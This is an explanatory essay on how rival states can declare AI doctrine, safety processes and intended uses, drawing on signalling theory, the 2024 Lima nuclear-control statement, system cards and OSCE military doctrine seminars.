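# Declarations of AI doctrine, safety processes and intended uses between rival states

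## What states can declare about AI when they cannot count it

In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to launch no major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding covers how the two armed forces make decisions, and it contains no figures for weapons, troops or computers that either side could compare with what the other holds.

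Diplomats class statements like this as confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary arrangements by which states share information or contacts to reduce the risk of war by misjudgement. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how the idea took shape in the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that war might come, but they wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision rather than an accident or a misunderstanding. They set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and in 1972 agreed on rules for warships that meet at sea. In 1975, thirty-five states adopted a first European set of measures at Helsinki. Arms control goes further, since it asks states to give up particular weapons or uses of them.

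Confidence-building measures are voluntary, which makes wary governments more willing to join them but also makes them easier to evade. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) lists the usual failures: states carry out the measures selectively, use them to deceive, or change course when their domestic politics changes. She adds that the measures do not address the root causes of a conflict.

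### Counts and accounts

Much of the older disclosure consisted of numbers. The 1999 Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold in three calendar years (Puscas, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, UNIDIR's fuller report of 2024). A rival can check such figures with satellites or inspectors, and finding a few hundred undeclared tanks would show that a declaration was false.

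An account of doctrine or procedure gives an inspector much less to work with. If a defence ministry writes that an officer must approve every strike, no object in a field corresponds to the sentence. The ministry has disclosed a way of deciding, and a rival will learn of departures from it late, or through spies, or never. Disclosure of how a state or developer decides, tests and deploys, as opposed to how much it holds, goes by the name of qualitative transparency. (A UN expert group on outer space drew a similar line in 2013 between measures about capabilities and measures about behaviours. The match is only rough, since an exercise is a behaviour and one can still count the tanks in it.)

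Counting works badly for AI. A trained model is a file that its holder can easily copy, so a rival told of "one model" would not know how many ships or offices run it. The same model can also summarise intelligence reports, write software and answer customers' questions. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper likens AI to computers or the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with discrete technologies such as missiles. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, whereas nobody can see a drone's programming from outside. Private firms also build most AI, and *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that the developer OpenAI held with a Berkeley research laboratory, warns that officials may not know what capabilities exist inside their own borders. Even the firms often discover what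 a new model can do only by testing it after training. Chips are a partial exception because they are physical and scarce, so governments have concentrated on hardware. But better algorithms, further training of existing models and freely available models all let a state do more with the same chips, and a count of chips does not show what their owner intends to do with them.

### Doctrine, process and intended use

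The 2013 outer-space group proposed testing any confidence-building measure by asking who carries it out and who could confirm that they have done so. For statements about AI, the answers depend heavily on whether the statement covers doctrine (who may decide to use force), process (how models are tested and released) or intended use (what a system is for).

The best-known example of declared doctrine comes from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima in November 2024. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, quote the White House on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Heads of state, or the ministries and generals under them, make such declarations.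 Their audience includes the rival's leaders and war planners, as well as the speaker's own officers, who can cite the text in internal arguments.

A machine that released a nuclear weapon without a human decision would contradict the Lima declaration. The Soviet Union reportedly built something close to that, a semi-automated retaliation system called Perimeter. A foreign government would struggle to discover a modern equivalent, since the evidence would lie in software and secret orders. Other doctrinal statements are easier to check. The CNAS paper gives the example of a state announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon, which any navy nearby could observe. Even so, if a ship fired first, the other side would not know whether the declaring government had lied or the ship had malfunctioned.

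Defence ministries and developers both make declarations about process. The Pentagon does so in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which Shoker and colleagues credit with some progress in clarifying which systems need special approval and from whom. A company makes a comparable declaration when it publishes the tests that a model must pass before release. Regulators, customers and the rival's own testing officials all have reason to read these texts. A system that went into service without the required test or approval would show the declaration to be false. Written records should exist, but the organisation making the claim holds them. The US military, for example, urges other states to conduct stringent legal reviews of new weapons but does not share its own reviews of specific ones, according to the CNAS paper. A rival can study the procedure and still not know whether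 anyone followed it. An accident would raise suspicions without settling them, because well-tested systems fail too.

Statements of intended use mostly come from companies. The standard form is the system card, a document that sets out what a model is for, its limits, and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. Companies write system cards for customers and domestic policymakers, not foreign governments. A contract or deployment outside the listed uses would be evidence against the card, for instance if a targeting unit ran a model that its maker had described as an office assistant. But the company cannot speak for an army that buys or copies its model.

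Outsiders also have trouble checking the card itself. Shoker and colleagues point out that cards often describe the base model, while the public gets a version the developer has refined further, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what a base model can do. Battlefield evidence may also be inconclusive. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon in combat, which led specialists to dispute what the drone had actually done.

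States can also make false declarations by mistake. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention fill in forms about their laboratories, laws and past weapons programmes, so the forms mix countable facts with accounts of policy. Puscas (2024) reports that states file them sparsely and inconsistently, mostly because they are unwilling, but that some wrong entries come from lack of time or poor coordination between agencies. A rival that spots an error cannot tell from the error alone whether it was deliberate.

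### Accidents, misperceptions and intentions

People who propose confidence-building measures tend to promise several distinct benefits at once. A declaration may help two states avoid accidents, correct a mistaken belief that one holds about the other, or reassure a rival about a government's intentions, meaning what it would do with weapons that work as designed.

Avoiding accidents requires very little trust. The CNAS paper compares a unilateral rule for autonomous ships to a driver who announces which side of the road he will use and suggests that others do the same. Two governments that detest each other can both gain from knowing the rule if neither wants a collision. The comparison fails when a state gains by breaking the rule. In the First World War, submarines could not obey the old law on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted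 submarine warfare followed.

A declaration can correct a rival's misperception only if the rival believes it. A state that thinks its rival is rushing untested AI systems into service will feel pressure to shorten its own tests, and the rival may respond in kind. Horowitz and Scharre call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. A credible account of the rival's testing would remove the pressure if the belief was wrong. If the rival is in fact skimping on tests, an honest account would confirm the fear and a dishonest one would create a new misperception.

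Accounts of a system's weaknesses could also help after something has gone wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system had first identified the aircraft as military. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and said nothing. Shoker and colleagues want system cards for military models to cover this kind of over-reliance, so that outsiders can interpret a system's behaviour after an accident. A government that had read such a card would have some reason to consider error before concluding that the strike was deliberate.

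None of this shows what a state intends. A state that plans to attack its neighbour still wants its drones to avoid collisions and its software to pass its tests, so it can sincerely publish careful rules on both. The CNAS paper also raises the possibility that openness about testing could help both sides test better, which would make accidents less likely but leave each facing an adversary with more reliable and therefore more effective weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave each government to decide whether accidents or a more effective adversary worries it more, and it is not obvious that openness would be reassuring on balance.

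Outside AI, India and China had a series of agreements covering their Himalayan border, but clashes still broke out in 2020. Both sides generally kept to their 1996 and 2005 agreements and avoided firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre judge probably held down the number of deaths. That judgement deserves some caution because it rests on a comparison with a clash that never happened. The United States and China also signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued.

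A measure meant to prevent accidents can fail because of how one side interprets it. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US Defense Secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who offered competing explanations. One is that Chinese officers saw confidence-building measures as a way to make brazen American behaviour look normal. Another is that nobody in the Chinese system wanted to carry the message upwards and take the blame.

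Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Lima statement on nuclear weapons did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Edge Singapore. He presented it as a simple place to start. So there was no pressing misperception to correct. The CNAS paper had noted three years earlier that most states would presumably sign such a pledge only if it already matched their practice, which is why cheating by the other side would do a signatory little harm. The same fact limits how much the pledge can reassure, because a government that gives up nothing by signing reveals little about what it would do if the pledge became inconvenient. For example, a government that came to fear a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond might well want an automated reply.

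### What the proposals of 2021 to 2024 ask for

In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre offered about a dozen measures as ideas to examine, not as recommendations. Several are qualitative: statements of principle on military AI, public commitments to rigorous testing, publication of testing procedures without technical detail, and a declared policy of human control over nuclear launch. Others involve things an outsider could see, such as markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas closed to autonomous systems, and a ban on crewless submarines or aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. None involves reporting how much AI a state has. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that a government that endorses ethical principles for AI while using AI for internal repression damages its own credibility and may damage the norm.

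The OpenAI-Berkeley workshop of 2023 produced a list for foundation models, the large general models that users adapt to many tasks. Most of the items are contacts and technical tools: hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks on AI-made content, joint exercises and shared test data. System cards are the main qualitative item. Shoker and colleagues also discuss publishing policies and procedures, and they arrange the options by how much each reveals. A state could publish its baseline tests and minimum performance standards. It could instead name only the officials who must approve worrying capabilities, or merely define which capabilities need that extra approval. The options that reveal the least are the ones a rival government might plausibly accept, but they also give the other side the least to check.

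UNIDIR's 2024 report contains ten proposals. At a workshop, Puscas had a diverse group of states score them from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and likely impact. The main qualitative proposals scored as follows.

| Proposal | What a state would disclose | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | General principles | 3.7 | 3.3 |
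| Publish good practice in AI testing | Process | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that might escalate | Doctrine | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for high-risk applications | Doctrine and intended use | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews of AI weapons work | Process | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The states were most willing to write national strategies. They expected agreed limits on dangerous uses to have more effect but found them harder to accept. The differences in scores are small, and Puscas treats the scores as illustrative of one consultation, but they fit her view of national strategies. She writes that these documents can signal that a state means to use the technology responsibly, but do not by themselves build trust among adversaries or settle how two governments would handle an incident involving an AI system.

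## How a statement changes a rival's beliefs: cheap talk, costly signals and self-binding

A government can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, to judge how far to believe a rival's promise of restraint. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is restrained and a 70% chance that it is aggressive. (Signalling theorists call this hidden disposition the sender's type.) Suppose too that a restrained state would make the promise 95% of the time. To apply the rule, the government also needs to know how often an aggressive state would make the same promise.

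Suppose 80% of aggressive states would make the declaration. Out of 1,000 rivals, 300 are restrained, and 285 of those make the declaration. So do 560 of the 700 aggressive ones. Restrained states therefore make 285 of the 845 declarations, and the listener's belief that the rival is restrained rises from 30% to only about 34%. If only 20% of aggressive states would make the declaration, they make 140 declarations instead of 560, and the listener's belief rises to about 67%. Restrained states behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often aggressive states make the declaration.

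Silence can be more informative than speech. In the 80% case, 15 restrained states and 140 aggressive ones say nothing, so a listener who hears nothing should lower its belief that the state is restrained to about 10%. When nearly every state joins a declaration, joining gains a state little but staying out loses it much more, so even insincere governments have a reason to join. Repetition also adds little, since a tenth declaration adds to the first nine only if an aggressive state would have found it harder to make.

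Whether an aggressive state would make a declaration 80% of the time or 20% depends on what it would gain from being believed and what it would lose by making the declaration. Bayes' rule does not explain that probability.

### What costless statements can tell a rival

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that carry no penalty for making or breaking them. In the standard account, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can inform a listener only as far as the two sides' interests overlap. In their best-known example, a sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver doesn't know the number and wants to choose an action that matches it, while the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance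 between the action and its own ideal.

In the case of reassurance, the number could stand for how harmless a state's plans are, and the action for how far its rival relaxes. The state always wants its rival to relax somewhat more than the facts justify, so exact honesty cannot last. If the rival believed precise figures, a state whose true number was 0.50 and whose bias was 1/20 would claim 0.55. The rival would learn to subtract the exaggeration, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But claims in broad categories can stay credible, because a state that wanted to exaggerate would have to move up a whole category, and its rival would then relax more than the state wanted.

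The state can send at most N distinguishable messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. The dividing lines between them fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the state cannot send even two distinguishable messages, and the rival may as well ignore whatever it says. With the bias at 1/20, the most reassuring message is also the vaguest, because it covers everything from 0.47 to 1. General professions of peaceful intent seem to be similarly reassuring and vague.

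The example is optimistic about rival states because it assumes that a sender would not want to be trusted beyond some point. A government planning an attack would like its victim to relax completely, whatever the truth, so the victim would learn nothing from any category the government announced. Interests overlap much more when both sides fear the same accident, so cheap talk works well for announcing how crewless ships will manoeuvre.

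Cheap talk can also be informative when claiming one thing means giving up another. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes a model by Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that says it cares more about one issue gives up its chance of concessions on the other, which makes the claim believable. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more convincing. A state that declares itself responsible in everything it does with AI makes no obvious sacrifice of this kind.

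### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states have about each other into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning is set by convention, such as a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers treat as evidence in its own right because they think it is tied to a state's capabilities or intentions. A defence ministry sends a signal when it writes that officers must approve every strike, and a foreign intelligence service finds an index when it sees the ministry's drone units practising with the approval step in place.

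Indices can mislead too, because a state that learns what its rival watches for can stage the behaviour. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) proposes judging both statements and conduct by their "fakeability", meaning how easily a sender could give the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Rosenstock argues that AI developers' explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent by themselves, because they would first have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. The argument also applies to governments. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as a hostile act, since the sender may have had no particular intention in sending it.

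Jervis found it odd that a great deal of diplomacy consists of cheap gestures. President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, did little for America's military position, so the Soviet Union had reason to discount them. One explanation is that these gestures carried costs that observers had overlooked.

### Four ways to put a price on a promise

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a state to make its statements more credible. It can sink costs, which means spending something now that it cannot get back. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a promise in public so that voters or allies would punish a breach.

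Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that sinking costs and tying hands differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Varying these two features separately gives two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs fall due now, but the state can offset them by doing what it said it would. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters has paid for the shelters either way, but they reduce its losses if war comes.

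Quek finds examples in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy evacuated the families of personnel at the Guantanamo base, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war without making an American victory more likely. Khrushchev received the hospital report, along with other intelligence, just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

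In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. The table gives one of their examples for each.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Committing in public to test and evaluate models |
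| Installment | Later | No | Keeping accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: keeping its word offsets the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

An expensive measure changes a rival's beliefs only if the expense deters insincere states more than sincere ones. A testing facility costs a lot, but an aggressive state also wants reliable weapons and might build the same one. Interpretable models are likewise useful to their owner whatever the owner intends. CSET also acknowledges a problem with the commercial examples, which is that private firms lead much of AI development and their interests may differ from those of the state where they are based.

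Quek also tested whether people respond to these costs, in experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read about a country threatening war over territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and each participant saw only one of the four kinds of cost. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

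| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made a threat no more credible than no cost at all, except when the country could recover them by keeping its word. With installment costs, even the high-cost threat was not reliably more credible than the costless one. Quek suggests that people discount future costs. The rows can't be compared closely, because ratings for a costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, and only the wording can explain that difference. The participants were members of the public, not officials, although Quek cites another study in which an elite sample responded much as ordinary people did.

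Every message in the experiments was a threat. This is a more serious limit here, because a government that publishes a restrained AI doctrine is trying to reassure its rivals.

### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

A costly gesture separates restrained states from aggressive states that only claim restraint when only the restrained ones are willing to make it. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained state and 6 to an aggressive one. Any gesture that costs between 6 and 10 then separates them. If it costs less than 6, both will make it, and if it costs more than 10, neither will. Within that range, the share of aggressive states that make the gesture falls from something like 80% towards zero, so a rival that sees it can firmly conclude that the state is restrained.

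Andrew Kydd, who wrote *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), held that states could always find cooperative gestures of the right size. He distinguished reassurance, in which two states reveal their motives so that a conflict of interest does not arise, from bargaining, in which they settle a conflict they already know they have. To reassure each other, two wary governments might begin with a trade treaty and go on to a security treaty if both honour it. If reassurance still failed, the natural conclusion was that at least one of the states was not benign.

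Yoder thinks this is too hopeful, and that assurances face obstacles that threats mostly avoid. One is that the balance of power changes. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger, so growing power makes its threats more believable. But its assurances become less believable, because a weak state has to cooperate whatever its aims and may behave differently when nobody can restrain it. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had shown few signs of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have cooperated at that stage to keep growing.

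A state also risks more by making a sincere assurance than by making a sincere threat. A government that intends to fight loses nothing by promising publicly to do so, and the weapons it buys to make the promise credible will help it in the war. A peaceful government that cuts its forces, or gives up an efficient weapon because it looks offensive, becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to the rival it hoped to reassure. Sincere states therefore tend to stick to weak gestures, which insincere states can easily copy.

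A state can also struggle to tell what motive lies behind a rival's gesture. China's push for control of the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or trade routes. The United States cares about some of these far more than others, and a China with hostile aims would have good reason to claim the ones that worry Washington least. In the 1930s Nazi Germany presented its expansion as reuniting ethnic Germans. Declarations about AI seem open to the same doubt. A state may keep humans in charge of nuclear launch because it fears malfunctions, and a rival would learn little from that about how the state means to use AI in a conventional war.

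Yoder does not rule out reassurance, and points out that the listening state can make its rival's behaviour more informative. It might take some precautions whatever the rival says, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Or it might withdraw from a region and watch what the rival does there. Both methods have drawbacks, and withdrawing could go badly wrong.

### When an aggressive state has far more to gain

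The examples so far have given trust a lower value for the aggressive state than for the restrained one. That could be true if the aggressive state means to act soon and has little use for a reputation, but the reverse is also possible. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to the restrained state and 50 to the aggressive one. No sunk cost can then show that a state is restrained, because the aggressive state will accept any cost that the restrained one will. Only the aggressive state would accept a cost between 10 and 50, so a gesture that costly would be evidence that the government making it is aggressive.

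Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that advanced AI could create a situation like this. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may not be possible. But a rival might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to show that it would not use its advantage to threaten other states' survival.

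Their appendices model this as a game between two states, A and B. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A signals restraint, and B then either starts a preventive war, which hurts both sides, or waits. If B waits, A acquires its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A restrained state gains nothing by exploiting it, but an aggressive one gains a great deal, and B loses more than it would have lost in the war.

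To illustrate Patell and Guest's algebra with numbers, suppose the war costs each side 10 and an aggressive A gains 40 from exploiting its advantage. A restrained A will accept a cost of up to 10 to send a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive A will accept up to 50, because the signal both prevents the war and lets it gain the 40. B therefore cannot use sunk costs to tell whether A is restrained or aggressive. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A bears both kinds of cost whatever it does later, so neither gives it a reason to hold back once it has the advantage.

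A penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise works differently. If the penalty is at least 40, even an aggressive A gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, so B can safely wait. (The same condition applies to a reducible cost, such as a deposit that A recovers by keeping its promise.) Both types of A will usually make such a promise, so B is reassured by the penalty but learns nothing about A's type. The exception is the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight the war at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B would catch up. The promise can then reveal A's type.

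Self-binding therefore needs a penalty larger than the prize, and Patell and Guest see two difficulties in supplying one. The power-shift problem is that the penalty must be large by future standards. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and the foreign governments meant to punish a breach might no longer be able to. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, because its leaders may lose office or the prospect of dominance may alter what they want.

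The final appendix quantifies the second difficulty. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today, but sees a probability p that A will have turned aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. B will hold off only if p is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from exploitation, p must be at most 10%, and a rival that follows American elections might well put it higher. Patell and Guest apply this result to promises backed by a penalty, but that seems to need a further assumption, because a penalty larger than the prize would also restrain a newly aggressive government, unless that government valued the prize more than expected or found a way around the penalty.

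Diplomacy has a modest role. Patell and Guest call private assurances a standard example of cheap talk, but they think regular contact over several years still provides some evidence. A rival can see whether American officials keep emphasising the same aims, and an assurance is less likely to be out of date if each new set of officials renews it.

### Who would punish a broken assurance

Most theories of self-binding rely on what political scientists call audience costs, the damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. Voters may well punish a president who threatens an adversary and then backs down, because he looks weak or incompetent. It is less clear that they would punish one who promised an adversary restraint and then broke the promise to gain an advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit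 the United States.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) and a separate experiment by Quek (2017) indicated that leaders could be penalised at home for breaking assurances, but Takei and Paolino (2023) failed to reproduce the result. Yoder reads the research as showing that audience costs are either weaker for assurances than for threats or absent. According to Patell and Guest, however, a later survey experiment by Takei, *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025), concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. That experiment concerned reputation abroad, so it may be compatible with the failed replication, since foreign governments could hold a breach against a leader even if voters at home do not.

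Another of Yoder's reservations about the two earlier experiments is that they simulated an acute crisis, in which a leader says "stop or I will attack, and if you stop I will not". That assurance is tied to a threat and applies to a single dispute. A published doctrine is meant to hold for years and across many disputes, so even a successful replication would have provided little evidence about such doctrines.

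If voters don't punish a country for breaking its word to a rival, its allies might, because the breach gives them reason to doubt their own agreements with it. But as Yoder points out, this works only if the allies matter to the country, could leave it, and dislike what it did. An ally that fears the same rival might welcome the breach.

Fearon had already doubted that leaders could tie their hands over long periods, because a promise that binds one leader does not bind the next in the same way. He thought sunk costs might be the only feasible long-term signal. Taken together with *Demonstrating Restraint*, this leaves a state in a difficult position, because promises backed by reputation may not last long enough and a rival learns little from sunk costs when the prize for deception is large.

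Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make the penalty more certain. Several of their proposals would strengthen the US Congress, so that a president who broke a promise of restraint would also have to defy or deceive legislators. Congress could require consultation before any use of force, tighten the rules on when presidents must report covert action, or stop the Pentagon from restricting reports on AI-derived weapons to a few members. The drafting would matter a great deal. For example, a war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an attack carried out by AI systems in an afternoon could fail both tests. New rules might also alarm a rival, who could take them as a sign that the weapons were coming.

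Other proposals do not rely on domestic politics. The United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, with the host agreeing to seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that physically cannot fire until an enemy has attacked, or systems that disable important American assets when they detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest acknowledge that these measures go far beyond what the United States would agree to today. A rival would also have to confirm that the United States had no other weapons without the constraints, which is harder than inspecting the constrained ones.

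### How much reassurance an uncertain rival needs

Patell and Guest regard the case above as the hardest one, because it assumes the rival is sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. A real government would not know whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would be the one to gain it, or whether Washington would use it to destroy another state. It might also expect to catch up, in which case American restraint would need to last only until then. Each of these considerations lowers the risk the rival perceives.

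Suppose the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being exploited, so that it attacks only when it puts the chance of exploitation above 10%. In the earlier example, a declaration that only 20% of aggressive states would make leaves the rival thinking there is a 33% chance that the speaker is aggressive. If the rival is certain that the advantage is coming, it still attacks, because 33% is above the threshold. But if it gives even odds that the advantage is possible, and even odds that the speaker would be the one to gain it, the risk falls to a quarter of 33%, or about 8%, and the rival holds off. Without the declaration, the risk would be 17.5% and the rival would attack. A declaration that 80% of aggressive states would make lowers the risk only to about 17%, so the rival would still attack.

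So a statement that falls well short of proof could prevent a war, provided that insincere states would usually not have made it. This is a fair reply to the claim that states can never reassure each other about AI. But preventing a war is a fairly low standard, because war is such a damaging precaution. Suppose the rival could protect itself equally well by a milder step, such as building up its own forces, that involved a loss of only 2. It would then take that step at any risk above 2%, including a risk of 8%. Yoder describes something similar between the United States and China, where uncertainty about Chinese intentions led Washington to hedge and compete but not to start a preventive war. Declarations about AI might likewise keep two states from attacking each other while doing little to slow an arms race between them.

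A government weighing a declaration can ask whether an insincere state would have said the same thing, and what the declaring state would lose by breaking its word. The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons does poorly on both counts, since neither side gave anything up by signing it and a breach would be hard to detect, let alone punish. The same two questions apply to the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to an AI developer's published safety framework. Customers and courts may be able to enforce such a framework, but they would be punishing a company, and the rival wants to know a state's intentions.

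## Military doctrine seminars and the exchange of strategy papers

Senior officers from rival states have met in Vienna at intervals since 1990 to explain their military doctrines and answer questions about them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) runs these seminars. Its 57 states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and it grew out of the conference that produced the Helsinki measures of 1975. Some researchers now recommend this form of disclosure for military AI, and the seminars provide three decades of experience with it.

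### From the invitation to the questions

The OSCE (2016) published a full record of the February 2016 seminar. The member states had agreed in July 2015 to hold it, through the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's standing body on military matters. The Netherlands chaired the seminar and invited chiefs of defence, other senior officials and academics. Governments proposed speakers, and the chair chose among them. It asked the main speakers to send their presentations three weeks ahead so that the other delegations could read them first.

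The four working sessions covered the security situation, emerging challenges, doctrines under revision, and what new doctrines meant for armed forces and arms control. The rules gave main speakers fifteen minutes, panellists five and anyone else three, and discouraged delegations from reading out prepared statements. A rapporteur wrote up each session without naming the states that spoke, though readers can identify some of them from the agenda. For example, the third speaker in the first session must have been Lieutenant General Tretiyak, an adviser to the chief of the Russian general staff.

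Tretiyak said that his country's doctrine had not changed in recent years and that it would use force only after exhausting non-violent means. When one delegation asked why Russia had refused to work on updating the Vienna Document on military transparency, he replied that the necessary conditions did not exist. Another asked why the states involved would not discuss changing a peacekeeping force that had finished its main task long ago, and he suggested asking the diplomats. In the last session, someone asked a panellist, evidently the American under secretary of state Rose Gottemoeller, about hypersonic missiles and her country's nuclear doctrine. The only recorded reply was that discussing new military technologies would be a good way to improve transparency.

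So a rival can ask about almost anything, but the speaker can decline to answer, and nobody can demand the papers behind an answer.

### What a listener can compare the answers with

The answers are more useful to a listener who also knows what the speaker's government buys and practises. Under the Vienna Document, states exchange some of this information every year. The document's chapter on defence planning, quoted in Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers each state's intentions on the "size, structure, training and equipment" of its forces and the "defence policy, doctrines and budgets related thereto". States also report training programmes, major purchases and, where they have the figures, estimates of later research spending. Any state may ask another to clarify its submission.

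The seminars are voluntary. The 2011 Document only encourages states to "hold periodic high-level military doctrine seminars", and each government decides how senior a delegation to send. The Document does not cover military uses of AI.

*Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area* (Müller 2001), first given at the 2001 seminar, explains what a neighbour can learn when a state's doctrine does not match its forces. If the doctrine is defensive but the forces are built to attack, the neighbour will suspect deception and plan accordingly. If the doctrine is aggressive but the forces are too weak to carry it out, the state is bluffing, probably out of fear, and discreet diplomacy may help. On this view, a seminar can be informative even when a speaker lies, as long as the listeners can observe the state's forces.

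At the 2016 seminar, for example, the Dutch chief of defence, General Tom Middendorp, complained in his opening address that Russia kept holding exercises with little or no warning, some with tens of thousands of troops. Listeners had to weigh Tretiyak's assurance that the doctrine had not changed against those exercises. An American speaker said that his country, by contrast, announced its exercises months ahead.

 

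### Vienna, January 1990

The first seminar ran from 16 January to 5 February 1990 and brought together the 35 states of the Helsinki process. The White House announced that military leaders would discuss "national military policies, forces, and budgets" (Fitzwater, 1990, *Statement Press Secretary Fitzwater Vienna Meeting*). General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first American presentation.

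Two Czechoslovak reserve colonels, Sládeček and Štěpánek, later printed long extracts from the speeches in *Vojenská strategie* (1992). Powell said that the United States had organised its forces to deter aggression and that an offensive strategy would be morally and politically indefensible for NATO. He also explained that NATO planned to strike the later waves of an attacking army because NATO was outnumbered and could not hold out against fresh armoured forces. A Soviet officer who only counted NATO's long-range weapons might have taken them for preparations to attack. Powell's explanation gave him a defensive reason for them, although the same weapons would have been useful in an offensive.

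Powell also said that the United States could not expect its allies to rely on declared positions for their security, and that it therefore asked them to maintain forces. His listeners from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had at least as much reason to be cautious about relying on such positions.

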